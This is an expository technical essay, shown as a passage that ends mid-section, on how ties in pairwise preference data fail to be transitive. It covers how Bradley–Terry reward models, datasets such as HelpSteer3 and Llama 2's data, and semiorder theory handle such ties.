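# Non-transitive ties in pairwise preference data and reward modelling

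## Ties in preference data and what an equivalence relation requires

People who compare two items often report a tie, saying that the items are the same or that they like both equally. Developers of language models use paired comparisons to train a reward model, whose scores for responses then guide the language model's training. Anyone who fits a model to such data has to decide what a tie means. Equality between numbers is transitive, which means that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. Ties between real items are not always transitive, because a person may find a and b the same, find b and c the same, and still prefer c to a.

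The standard example is a row of coffee cups from Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), quoted in Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010). A person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups. Cup 0 holds one cube, and each later cup holds one hundredth of a cube more than the last, so cup 400 holds five. Nobody can taste a difference of one hundredth of a cube, so the person is indifferent between neighbouring cups but still prefers cup 0 to cup 400. Halpern's *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (2018) gives a version with single grains, in which a cup with one more grain tastes the same, but a cup with 1,000 grains does not taste like a cup with none. Both versions are thought experiments, and Luce called the outcome evident and reported no tasting.

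Three of the 401 cups are enough to break the rule from arithmetic. The person compares cup 0 with cup 1, then with cup 2, and so on until they first state a preference, at some cup k. This must happen after cup 1 and no later than cup 400. So cup 0 ties with cup k−1, cup k−1 ties with cup k, and the person prefers cup 0 to cup k. If a is cup k, b is cup k−1 and c is cup 0, then a ties with b, b ties with c, and c beats a. Three items in this pattern form a non-transitive triple.

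The usual explanation is that the senses have limited resolution. A just noticeable difference is the smallest difference a person detects at a stated success rate, such as naming the sweeter of two cups correctly three times out of four. Suzuki traces the idea to the psychophysicist Fechner. The difference can depend on the starting point, so it need not be the same for the first cube as for the fifth. Suppose it is a fifth of a cube all along the row for one person, who answers "same" whenever two cups are closer together than that. Cups 0 and 15 tie, cups 15 and 30 tie, and cups 0 and 30 do not. Any just noticeable difference above zero has this effect if the items are close enough together. The example is simplified in that the taster switches from "same" to a preference at a sharp line. In practice, detection improves gradually as the difference grows, and the success rate that counts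 as "noticing" is a convention.

### Equivalence relations and classes

An equivalence relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. One example is the relation "has the same number of words as" between responses from a language model. Every response has the same number of words as itself (reflexive). If a has the same number of words as b, then b has the same number as a (symmetric). If a has the same number of words as b, and b has the same number as c, then a has the same number as c (transitive).

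Many familiar relations lack at least one of these properties. "Is at least as long as" is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, since a long response is at least as long as a short one but not vice versa. "Is longer than" is transitive but neither reflexive nor symmetric. "Differs in length by at most ten words from", which most resembles a tie, is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. It holds between responses of 100 and 108 words and between responses of 108 and 116 words, but not between responses of 100 and 116 words.

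An equivalence relation sorts items into separate classes, where the class of an item x contains everything equivalent to x. Every item belongs to its own class because the relation is reflexive. Suppose the class of x and the class of y share an item z. Then x is equivalent to z, and z is equivalent to y by symmetry, so x is equivalent to y by transitivity. Everything else in the class of x is then also equivalent to y, so it belongs to the class of y. The same argument shows that everything in the class of y belongs to the class of x, so the two classes are the same. Conversely, if someone sorts items into separate boxes by any method, "is in the same box as" is an equivalence relation.

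Economists long relied on transitive ties. As Luce noted, utility theory generally took indifference to be transitive, which groups items into indifference classes or, on a graph, the indifference curves found in textbooks. He objected that people cannot discriminate between utilities as finely as such a theory requires, and he set out axioms for the semiorder, a preference relation in which ties need not be transitive.

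One non-transitive triple makes the sorting impossible, however many other comparisons in the dataset are consistent. Because a ties with b and b ties with c, each pair must go in the same class. Since b has only one class, all three must share it, which would make a and c tied, but the person prefers c to a.

Sorting the cups into more than one class requires two neighbouring cups to fall into different classes. Halpern illustrates this with a robot whose sweetness sensor works in steps of ten grains, so that cups with 0 to 9 grains give a reading of 0, cups with 10 to 19 grains give a reading of 1, and so on. If the sensor never errs, "gives the same reading as" is an equivalence relation, but the robot can tell 9 grains from 10 and cannot tell 10 from 19. Human tasters do not appear to work like that. In Luce's row no neighbouring pair is distinguishable, so if ties were an equivalence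 relation, all 401 cups would be in a single class, including cups 0 and 400.

A data-cleaning script that groups tied responses, then merges groups that share a member, treats ties as transitive. In a long chain of responses, each tied with the next, it can put two responses in the same group even when raters clearly prefer one to the other. Any script that avoids this has to overrule at least one rater's answer.

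Reflexivity and symmetry can also fail. A rater who sees the same response twice might state a preference, and a rater might answer "same" when a comes first but prefer b when b comes first. Because of this second risk, designers of automated comparisons include a warning about response order in their instructions. Transitivity is the harder problem because it can fail even when a rater is attentive and perfectly consistent.

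### How developers collect comparisons

Pairwise preference data are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Each data point in the second step consists of a prompt, two responses, and a rater's verdict on the responses.

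The interface determines which answers a rater can give. In one of the earliest interfaces, used in research at the AI developer Anthropic in 2022, a rater talked with the model and had to choose between two possible answers. This is a forced choice, meaning that the rater must pick one item and cannot answer "same". Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, has a button for a tie. Developers also use an LLM judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a human rater. A widely copied prompt for these judges allows three verdicts: A is better, B is better, or a tie. Other interfaces have the rater indicate how strong the preference is, using ordered categories that might run from "much better" through "slightly better" to "about the same".

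Preference pairs can also come from rankings. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, raters ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the developers turned each ranking into all its possible pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine. Pairs from one ranking can never contain a non-transitive triple, because if response A shares a place with B, and B shares a place with C, then A and C share that place too. Non-transitive ties can appear only when raters judge the pairs separately, so their absence from a dataset built on rankings is no evidence about how people perceive the responses.

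According to Lambert, the most common practice with graded answers is to keep only the direction of the preference for training, so "much better" and "slightly better" both become one chosen response and one rejected response. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its developers trained with a margin that pushed the scores of the two responses further apart for a clear win than for a narrow one. They dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale. A margin requires one response to be preferred, so it doesn't apply to ties.

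Outsiders can see little of how this works in practice. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also shows two responses ChatGPT offered him that were very close in content, as an example of how noisy such data can be. One would expect a rater to answer "same" for pairs like that, if the interface allows it.

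### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a latent score, a number that nobody observes and that comparisons reflect with noise. In the original form each item has a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers a to b is a's share of the two strengths:

P(a over b) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))

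An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. For training it is more convenient to write each strength as the exponential of a score r that can take any value, positive or negative. The formula then becomes

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 0.1 gives about 52%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only differences count, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

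A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single score. Training shows it a pair, computes both scores, and applies this loss:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is small when the model gives the chosen response the higher score and large when it gives the rejected response the higher score. It is about 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the rejected response leads by 1. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected responses down.

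Neither formula allows for a tie, because the chance of a over b and the chance of b over a always add up to 100%. Equal scores imply that raters who must choose will split evenly, not that they would call the responses equal. We could still treat each tie as a requirement that the two scores be equal. For a non-transitive triple, that gives r(a) = r(b) and r(b) = r(c), so r(a) = r(c), and the model predicts an even split between a and c even though the rater preferred c.

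### Ties that are not transitive, and preferences that run in a circle

The word "intransitive" also covers a different failure, in which strict preferences form a cycle, such as a over b, b over c, and c over a. Suppose a rater compares responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and picks whichever wins on two of the three. The order from best to worst is a, b, c on accuracy; b, c, a on brevity; and c, a, b on tone. The rater prefers a to b because of accuracy and tone, b to c because of accuracy and brevity, and c to a because of brevity and tone.

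No assignment of scores can reproduce a cycle, since r(a) would have to be higher than r(b), r(b) higher than r(c), and r(c) higher than r(a). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data must treat at least one of the three preferences as noise. A non-transitive triple is much milder. The coffee cups can still be ordered from least sugar to most, and every preference the taster states agrees with that order. The taster states no preference only when two cups have similar amounts of sugar. Evidence of cyclic preferences is therefore not evidence about ties, and someone can reject cycles as irrational or as error while accepting that ties are not transitive.

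### What "same" refers to

When a rater answers "same", the sameness might lie in the items, in the rater's perceptions of them, or only in the answer.

Cups of coffee are easy to compare because anyone with a good enough scale can weigh the sugar. "Contains as much sugar as" is an equivalence relation, and no two cups in Luce's row contain the same amount. Responses from a language model are harder to compare. Two responses with identical text are the same item, but raters who call a tie usually mean that the two are equally good, and there is no scale for measuring how good a response is.

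Perceptions are what a person tastes or thinks on a particular occasion. The same cup may taste sweeter in the morning than after three sugary drinks, and a response may look better after a string of bad ones. Whether sameness of perception is transitive is disputed. Halpern argues that it can be, even when people's reports of their perceptions are not.

If Luce's taster were asked about every pair, the answers would include many non-transitive triples. A dataset contains only the answers, so it would look the same whether transitivity failed in the taster's perceptions or in the step from perception to answer.

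A reward model assigns each response a numerical score, so "has the same score as" is an equivalence relation regardless of how the raters answered. The designer has to decide whether equal scores should represent an equivalence relation among the responses themselves, among raters' perceptions of them, among the raters' answers, or none of these.

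## The view that one reward score fitted to forced choices is enough

Most developers fit a single score with the Bradley–Terry loss without deciding what a tie refers to, and recent textbooks present this as the normal method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual record in a preference dataset is a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, which leaves no place for a tie. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on differences in reward. It justifies the Bradley–Terry model by its simple loss, but concedes that raters' preferences vary for reasons the model leaves out. There is a good case for the practice that does not depend on ties being transitive.

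### Closeness without ties

Making equal scores an equivalence relation seems to do little harm. Apart from rounding, a network with a continuous range of outputs will hardly ever give two different responses exactly the same score. Luce's 401 cups would get 401 different scores, so cup 0 and cup 400 would not be tied.

The choice probability carries the information that a tie would otherwise carry. Suppose many raters must choose between a and b, and a share p of them choose a. If d is the score of a minus the score of b, the average loss is

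average loss = p × log(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − p) × log(1 + exp(d))

The slope of this curve is the model's predicted chance that a is chosen over b, minus p. The loss is therefore lowest when the prediction equals the share of raters who chose a. If 57.4% choose a, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.3, and if exactly half do, it is lowest at a gap of zero.

Take three responses a, b and c with scores 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The model's predictions are

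P(b over a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) = 0.574
P(c over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) = 0.574
P(c over a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) = 0.646

Suppose we call two responses "same" whenever the favourite's chance of winning is under 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of less than about 0.405. Then a ties with b, b ties with c, and c beats a. The triple is non-transitive, although the underlying scores are transitive. A developer who needs ties, say for a leaderboard, can apply such a cut-off to the finished model. Threshold models estimate the cut-off from data, but on this view they aren't needed to train a reward model.

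The argument assumes that raters disagree more when responses are closer in quality. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives some support. Its raters chose the better of two responses and then graded how much better it was. The helpfulness reward model matched their choice on 80.7% of the helpfulness test pairs they graded "significantly better", 67.5% of those graded "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better / unsure". Accuracy near 50% could mean that raters were close to guessing or that the reward model missed subtle differences. But Meta also found that raters agreed with each other more often on clearly different responses, which a weak reward model can't explain.

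Individual raters are also inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a dataset of preferences about how language models use their memory, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. Judgments of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on pairs graded "much better".

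Another piece of evidence is weaker than it looks because the data had already been filtered for agreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.30 between the strength of one annotator's preference and agreement with the other annotators, over 57,566 votes in an NVIDIA dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who describe the dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had annotators score each pair of responses from −3 to 3, with no zero. They kept the three scores that agreed most, then removed any sample in which those three spanned more than 2 points. If one annotator gave a 2 or a 3, no remaining annotator can have favoured the other response, since even a −1 would be at least 3 points away. The filter therefore guarantees agreement for all but the weakest preferences. The 2026 paper itself warns against reading its 100% agreement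 rates as universal agreement.

Reward datasets typically compare each response only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*). Developers therefore rarely run into non-transitive triples, because finding one requires comparing three responses with each other. The drawback of comparing each response only once is that if b beats a, the data for that pair look the same whether 57% or 95% of raters would agree. The network can learn that a pair is close only by generalising from similar pairs.

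### Three ways of handling ties

In practice developers forbid ties, drop them, or enter each one as half a win for each response.

Llama 2's developers did not allow ties in the preference data used to train its reward models. Raters had to choose a winner even when unsure, and grade how much better it was. The grade set the margin used in training, which in one version was 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0, from the strongest preference to the weakest, which included "unsure". A margin of 0 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so an "unsure" choice still pushed the two scores apart. If unsure raters are guessing, these pushes should roughly cancel out over many similar pairs. "Unsure" answers became more common as the models improved and raters saw more pairs of equally good responses. Meta did allow "about the same" when people compared finished Llama 2 models with competitors, and reported the ties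 alongside wins and losses.

Llama 3's developers also required raters to pick a winner. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), raters graded each preference on a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "marginally better", and the developers trained the reward model only on pairs with the top two grades. This removes the pairs from which the model could learn that some responses are close, so the argument from choice probabilities supports Llama 2's method better than Llama 3's.

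There is still some reason to drop close pairs. Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt and built a dataset by pairing the middle two. Reward models trained on those pairs often didn't help choose better responses. The labels contained simulated errors, which were most frequent for close pairs. But their remedy was to compare responses to different prompts, so the result does not show that dropping close pairs is the best option.

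HelpSteer3's annotators could not answer "same" either, but the data contains ties because Wang and colleagues average the three annotators' scores and round to the nearest whole number. Scores of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, so a pair can become a tie even when two of the three annotators preferred the same response. Wang and colleagues release the tied pairs but don't train reward models on them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models trained on labels from weaker models, also removes pairs with equal scores, on the grounds that they give no clear preference signal.

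Dropping ties can discard a lot of data. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores ties in training and testing on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison. Ties make up 26.32% of the annotations that remain after filtering out overlong texts.

The half-win treatment goes back at least to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched two clips of one to two seconds and could prefer one, mark them as equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers gave each clip in an equal pair half the weight and left out pairs that people could not compare, so they did not treat incomparability as equality. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, treats ties the same way. Its comparisons have scores from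 −1 to 1. A score of 0 becomes a 50% label, and any other score becomes a full win for the preferred answer, however slight the preference.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) still uses the half-win rule, counting each tie as half a vote for each side, on MultiPref among other datasets. Whether ties are counted this way or dropped, as in *ResponseRank*, can determine whether a single pair is treated as close or as a clear win. Suppose one annotator prefers A and three answer "tie". With half votes, A gets 2.5 votes out of 4, or 62.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.51 in score. If the ties are dropped, the only remaining vote is for A, and the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows.

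### The half-win rule treats a tie as equality

Entering a tie as half a win for each response means setting p to one half in the average loss above:

loss for a tie = ½ × log(1 + exp(−d)) + ½ × log(1 + exp(d))

The slope is now the model's predicted probability that a beats b, minus one half. It is negative when a scores below b and positive when a scores above b, so the loss has a single minimum, 0.693, where the scores are equal. Whichever response scores higher, the loss rises to 0.704 at a gap of 0.3, 0.813 at a gap of 1 and 1.549 at a gap of 3.

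That target is right when the two items really are equal. In some experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a simulated rater that preferred whichever clip earned more reward in the underlying game. In Atari games both clips often earned nothing, and the simulated rater marked them as equal. These ties were transitive because they came from equality between two numbers. Christiano and colleagues remark that ties are informative as long as they are not too common.

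A rater who calls two responses "the same" may not mean that their scores are equal. In the example with scores 0, 0.3 and 0.6, a large group of raters forced to choose between a and b would split 57.4% to 42.6%, and the fitted gap would be 0.3. If the interface offers a tie and everyone chooses it, the half-win rule gives a target gap of zero for a and b, and likewise for b and c. Together these targets imply that a and c are also equal, so the rule treats ties as transitive, an assumption that forced choice seemed to avoid.

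Each tie only pulls the two scores towards equality, though, and other comparisons can outweigh it. The loss curve for a tie is almost flat near zero, so a gap of 0.3 raises the loss by just 0.011. If we fit scores to only one non-transitive triple, with one answer per pair, the total loss is lowest when the scores in each tied pair are about 0.76 apart and those of a and c are about 1.51 apart. The model then ranks c above a, but it also predicts that raters would choose c over b, and b over a, 68% of the time.

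### Whether only the order matters

Fitting one reward score to forced choices has worked well in practice. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million curated pairs using only the Bradley–Terry objective, and their best 8-billion-parameter model beat all existing open reward models on seven benchmarks. When they compared variants of an earlier 27-billion-parameter model, the original had the best average, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. They caution that this comparison covers one model series, and they credit much of their success to data quality. Since every training pair has a winner, the results do not show what ties would have added.

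Sun and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a simple method might be enough. Developers use a reward model to find better responses, so in their view it only has to put responses in the right order. They call this order consistency. If r is the true reward and r̂ is the learned one, then for any two distinct responses x and y (each taken together with its prompt) they require

(r̂(x) − r̂(y)) × (r(x) − r(y)) > 0

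The product is positive when both differences have the same sign. Any learned reward that meets the condition is a strictly increasing transformation of the true one. This is enough for best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Changing the scores from 0, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0, 3 and 100 does not change which response it picks.

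If only the order of the scores matters, the Bradley–Terry model is optional. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to predict separately for each response whether it had won or lost, and used the output as the score. In more than 12,000 runs that used the scores to pick the best of 500 responses, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The annotators were existing reward models, with simulated errors that became more frequent as two scores got closer. This design built in the assumption that closeness produces disagreement, so the results cannot confirm it.

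The condition also cannot hold when two responses have exactly the same true reward, because the second difference is then zero and no learned reward can make the product positive. Sun and colleagues must therefore assume that true rewards never tie. This is reasonable for real numbers, but it leaves open what we can infer when a rater judges two responses to be the same.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument from choice probabilities relies on score differences to show which responses are close, and order consistency does not guarantee that those differences are right. Doubling the scores in the earlier example to 0, 0.6 and 1.2 preserves their order, but it raises the predicted chance that the higher-scored of two neighbouring responses is chosen from 0.574 to 0.646. That chance is now above the 0.6 cut-off for a tie, so no ties are left.

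Differences between scores also matter in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to settings such as sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks one option for the situation at hand. They did not test PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a language model's weights to raise its average reward, because 12,000 such runs would have taken too much computation. That average depends on the size of the rewards. With scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, always giving the middle response yields an average of 0.3, and so does alternating between the best and the worst. If the top score is 1 instead, alternating yields 0.5, although the order of the responses is the same.

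Small gaps in reward can matter a lot under Llama 2's objective, which subtracts from the reward a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A reward lead of d therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(d / β). With β = 1, a lead of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 1.35. Meta rescaled the rewards and set β to 0.01 for its two smaller models, so a lead of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by 2.7. Training ran for a few hundred steps and presumably stopped well short of this optimum, but it still pushes the model towards it even when raters would see no difference between the responses.

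In Meta's margin experiment, for example, adding the larger margin raised the share of pairs the reward model ordered correctly only from 62.5% to 62.9%, but it shifted the scores towards two extremes. *Llama 2* warns that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to that kind of change.

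## The view that indifference itself is not transitive

Armstrong, Luce and Fishburn, the main early theorists of intransitive indifference, held that people can't distinguish options that differ too little, and that this limit is part of preference itself. They concluded that a theory of preference should not require indifference to be transitive. Developers who fit one score to forced choices don't have to take a position on this, because they never have to decide what a tie is.

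In *Utility and the theory of welfare*, the economist Armstrong (1951) rejected welfare economics' assumption that a person who is indifferent between two situations is equally well off in both. He called it untenable because indifference is not transitive, which Luce's coffee cups later illustrated. He still took each person's welfare to be determinate, with perceptible preferences reflecting only its larger variations.

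Luce formalised the idea with a function that gives the smallest change a person would notice at each level of utility. Economists mostly kept assuming that preferences form a weak order, a ranking in which items can share a place. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, pointed out that this assumes people can tell options apart almost perfectly. Fishburn's survey *Intransitive Indifference in Preference Theory* (1970) examined the consequences of dropping the weak-order assumption for consumer theory, expected utility and social choice.

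Roberts (1970), in *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?*, explained the reasoning to military planners who had to combine experts' judgments. If no set of numbers reproduces people's preferences, one can persuade them to change their preferences, accept numbers that fit approximately, or relax the requirement that the numbers must meet. Entering ties as half-wins in a Bradley–Terry model is an example of the second option. Roberts recommended the third. He argued that measuring things means assigning numbers so that a relation between the numbers matches a relation between the things, as weights in grams match "heavier than". The relation between the numbers can be "larger by more than a certain amount" instead of "larger than", in which case indifference means that the numbers are close rather than equal.

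### The axioms of a semiorder

A semiorder is a preference relation of this kind. Luce gave it its name, although the mathematician Norbert Wiener had introduced the idea some forty years earlier. The axioms in common use come from Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, who published them in 1958. Van Rooij and Kochari (2019), in *Grounding a pragmatic theory of vagueness on experimental data*, state them in a form that comes to this, where "beats" means that the person prefers the first item to the second:

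1. No item beats itself.
2. If a beats b and c beats d, then a beats d or c beats b (or both).
3. If a beats b and b beats c, then for any item d, a beats d or d beats c (or both).

The first axiom excludes the rater who sees the same response twice and prefers one copy.

A rater might prefer poem a to poem b and program c to program d, but answer "same" whenever a poem is compared with a program. No single score with a fixed threshold can produce these answers. If a scores at least as high as c, then a leads d by at least as much as c does, so a must beat d. If c scores higher than a, then c leads b by more than a does, so c must beat b. Either result contradicts the rater's answer of "same" for that pair.

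If a rater prefers a detailed answer to a short one, and the short one to a wrong one, the third axiom rules out a fourth answer that the rater finds equal to all three. With a fixed threshold, the detailed answer leads the wrong one by more than two thresholds, so no answer can be within one threshold of both.

The axioms imply that strict preferences are transitive, without assuming it directly, but they allow ties that are not. Suppose a beats b and b beats d. Substituting b for c in the second axiom shows that a beats d or b beats b. The first axiom rules out the latter, so a beats d.

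Scott and Suppes proved that for any finite set of items, a relation satisfies the three axioms exactly when there is a score u and a positive threshold δ such that

x beats y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ

Scores with a threshold satisfy the axioms, which is easy to check. The converse is more useful because it lets someone tell from the answers alone whether a score and a fixed threshold could have produced them.

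### A four-item example

Van Rooij and Kochari give an example with a threshold of 1 and four items, w, x, y and z, which score 4, 3.2, 2.4 and 1.6. Neighbours are 0.8 apart, so w ties with x, x with y, and y with z. The other pairs are at least 1.6 apart, so w beats y, x beats z, and w beats z. The ties are therefore non-transitive in two triples, (w, x, y) and (x, y, z).

Treating ties as an equivalence relation would contradict all three preferences. A weak order can contradict fewer answers, but it must contradict at least one. For example, if w and x share first place and y and z share second, the tie between x and y becomes a preference for x. A semiorder reproduces all six answers.

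Other scores, such as 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0, would also fit. Any scores that fit must put neighbours at most 1 apart and w more than 1 above y, so w can lead y by at most 2. Forced choices from a perfectly consistent rater, who would pick w over y every time, would not set this upper limit. Under a fixed threshold, a tie therefore gives evidence about the distance between items, which their order alone does not.

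With many closely spaced items, the limits become tight. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, write that just noticeable differences determine an almost unique utility function. They also use these differences to compare utilities between people, weighting each person's utility by the inverse of that person's just noticeable difference. A developer who pooled raters this way would be making the ethical assumption that one barely noticeable improvement counts the same for everyone.

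### Indirect comparison through a third item

Two items that tie with each other can still have different results against a third. In the example, w and x tie, but w beats y while x only ties with y, which is a reason to put w above x. In general, a ranks above b indirectly if a beats some item that b does not beat, or if some item beats b but does not beat a. By this test, x ranks above y because x beats z and y does not, and y ranks above z because x beats z but not y. This gives a complete ranking of the four items, even though there are three ties among them.

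The same test works along Luce's row of coffee cups. Suppose again that the taster prefers less sugar and notices a difference of a fifth of a cube or more. Cups 0 and 1 taste the same, but the taster prefers cup 0 to cup 20, which has exactly a fifth of a cube more, and cannot tell cup 1 from cup 20. Every pair of neighbours has some cup in the row that separates them in this way, so a taster who never errs can in principle put all 401 cups in order without tasting a difference between neighbours.

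Under the axioms, one item cannot provide indirect evidence for a over b while another provides it for b over a. The second axiom rules out the case in which a beats c but b does not, and b beats d but a does not. It also rules out the mirror image, in which c beats b but not a, and d beats a but not b. In the only other kind of conflict, a beats c but b does not, and d beats a but not b. The third axiom rules this out because d beats a and a beats c, which requires that d beat b or b beat c, and neither holds.

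Van Rooij and Kochari note that in a semiorder, comparing items indirectly, through a third item, gives a weak order. They suggest that people can compare items directly when they are rushed or under mental load, but that the finer order takes more time or exact measurement. Items that no third item separates are interchangeable, and "is interchangeable with" is an equivalence relation. *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders* (Estevan, 2020) cites the corresponding theorem and notes that ordinary indifference in a semiorder may not be transitive. Interchangeability is stricter than a tie, because a third item can separate tied items.

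We can always choose the scores of a finite semiorder so that two items have the same score exactly when they are interchangeable. If a reward model gave such scores, having the same score would be an equivalence relation, but being tied would not. Two responses with the same score would do equally well against everything else, whereas a tie would mean only that the scores are close.

This method has practical limits. Interchangeability depends on which other items are available. If the row had only cups 0 to 15, every cup would tie with every other, so none could be separated; adding cup 20 separates cup 0 from cup 1. One wrong answer near the threshold can also reverse an indirect ranking. Finally, the method needs many comparisons for each item, but Sun and colleagues observed that reward datasets typically compare each response only once.

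### Thresholds that vary between items

A fixed threshold is a strong assumption, because some responses are harder to judge than others. A rater who can rank three short answers confidently may be unsure where a ten-page proof belongs. An interval order allows for this by giving each item a range of values instead of one number. One item beats another if its whole range lies above the other's. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) interprets the width of the range as a perceptual threshold that depends on the item. If all the ranges have the same width, the result is a semiorder.

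Suppose the three short answers have the ranges 4 to 5, 2 to 3 and 0 to 1, and the proof has the range 0.5 to 4.5. The first answer beats the second and the second beats the third, but the proof ties with all three because its range overlaps theirs. The third semiorder axiom forbids this pattern. The first two axioms still hold, and together they define an interval order. Davis-Stober and colleagues report that four labelled items can form 183 different semiorders and 207 different interval orders. The 24 additional interval orders are the 24 ways of labelling this pattern.

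Indirect comparison no longer gives a single ranking here. The first answer beats the second but not the proof, which suggests that the proof is better than the second answer. But the second answer beats the third and the proof does not, which suggests the opposite. A reward model that outputs one number per response and uses one fixed threshold cannot reproduce these preferences. It would have to output two numbers for each response, such as the top and bottom of the response's range.

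Not every varying threshold causes this trouble. By Weber's law, the smallest change in a magnitude that people notice is a constant proportion of the magnitude itself. If the proportion is a tenth, people need a difference of more than 10 units at 100 and more than 100 units at 1,000. According to van Rooij and Kochari, Fults had raised this against semiorders, since their threshold does not grow. But with a proportion of a tenth,

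x beats y if and only if g(x) > 1.1 × g(y)

where g is the positive magnitude of each item. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

x beats y if and only if log g(x) > log g(y) + log 1.1

The threshold is now about 0.095 everywhere, and the relation is a semiorder with the logarithm of g as its score. Van Rooij and Kochari prove more generally that the relation is still a semiorder whenever the threshold rises with the magnitude, by whatever rule. A case like the proof is troublesome because the item's threshold is wide for reasons unrelated to how good the item is.

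Response quality has no physical scale, so it is unclear whether anything like Weber's law applies to it. If raters declare ties more often among excellent responses than among poor ones, a designer can still fit one score and one threshold by stretching or compressing the score.

Theorists have relaxed the fixed threshold in many other ways. Fishburn (1997), in *Generalizations of Semiorders*, distinguished nine classes that are not equivalent. But Roberts (1969), in *On Nontransitive Indifference*, compared the measurement models proposed up to then and found most of them equivalent, so models that are formulated differently can still allow the same preferences.

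### A band where either answer may be given

Semiorders and interval orders both have a sharp boundary between differences the person always calls "same" and differences the person never does. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (Hamburger, McConnell and colleagues, 2017) replaces this boundary with a band between two thresholds, t1 and t2. The person does not report a preference for x over y if x leads by less than t1, and does if x leads by more than t2. In between, either answer may occur. This fits the common finding in perception research that people notice some differences only some of the time.

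The band also allows strict preferences that are not transitive. If t1 is 1 and t2 is 2, and a leads b by 1 and b leads c by 1, the person may report preferring a to b and b to c, yet answer "same" for a and c, which are 2 apart. Strict preferences still cannot form a cycle.

Hamburger and colleagues use the ratio t2/t1 to measure how far a set of answers departs from a semiorder. To see where the ratio comes from, go round a loop of items, where each step leads either from an item to one that beats it or between two tied items. Each step of the first kind raises the score by at least t1, and each tie lowers it by at most t2. Because the loop ends where it began, the rises and falls must cancel, so

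t2 / t1 ≥ (number of preferences in the loop) / (number of ties in the loop)

Suppose four responses form a chain, each beating the next, and a fifth ties with all of them. One loop goes from the bottom of the chain to the top through three preferences and returns through two ties with the fifth response, so t2 must be at least 1.5 times t1. The intransitive preferences in the previous example need a ratio of 2. Hamburger and colleagues prove that the loop with the highest ratio determines how wide the band has to be, and they give a fast algorithm for finding that loop.

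Semiorders whose ties are not transitive have a ratio of 1. A set with a ratio of 1 is not always a semiorder, because the definition permits either answer when the lead equals the threshold exactly. For example, the three short answers and the long proof have a ratio of 1 but do not form a semiorder. A developer with raters' answers for every pair in a set could use the ratio to summarise how well one score explains them, but a single careless answer can raise it.

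### Cutting choice probabilities at different levels

A different way to soften the boundary starts from how often a person prefers one item to another when forced to choose. Let P(x, y) be the share of occasions on which the person picks x over y, and count x as beating y only if this share is above some cut-off between 50% and 100%. Van Rooij and Kochari credit Luce, in a paper of 1958, with showing that the result is a semiorder if the probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity:

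if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) is at least as large as the larger of the two

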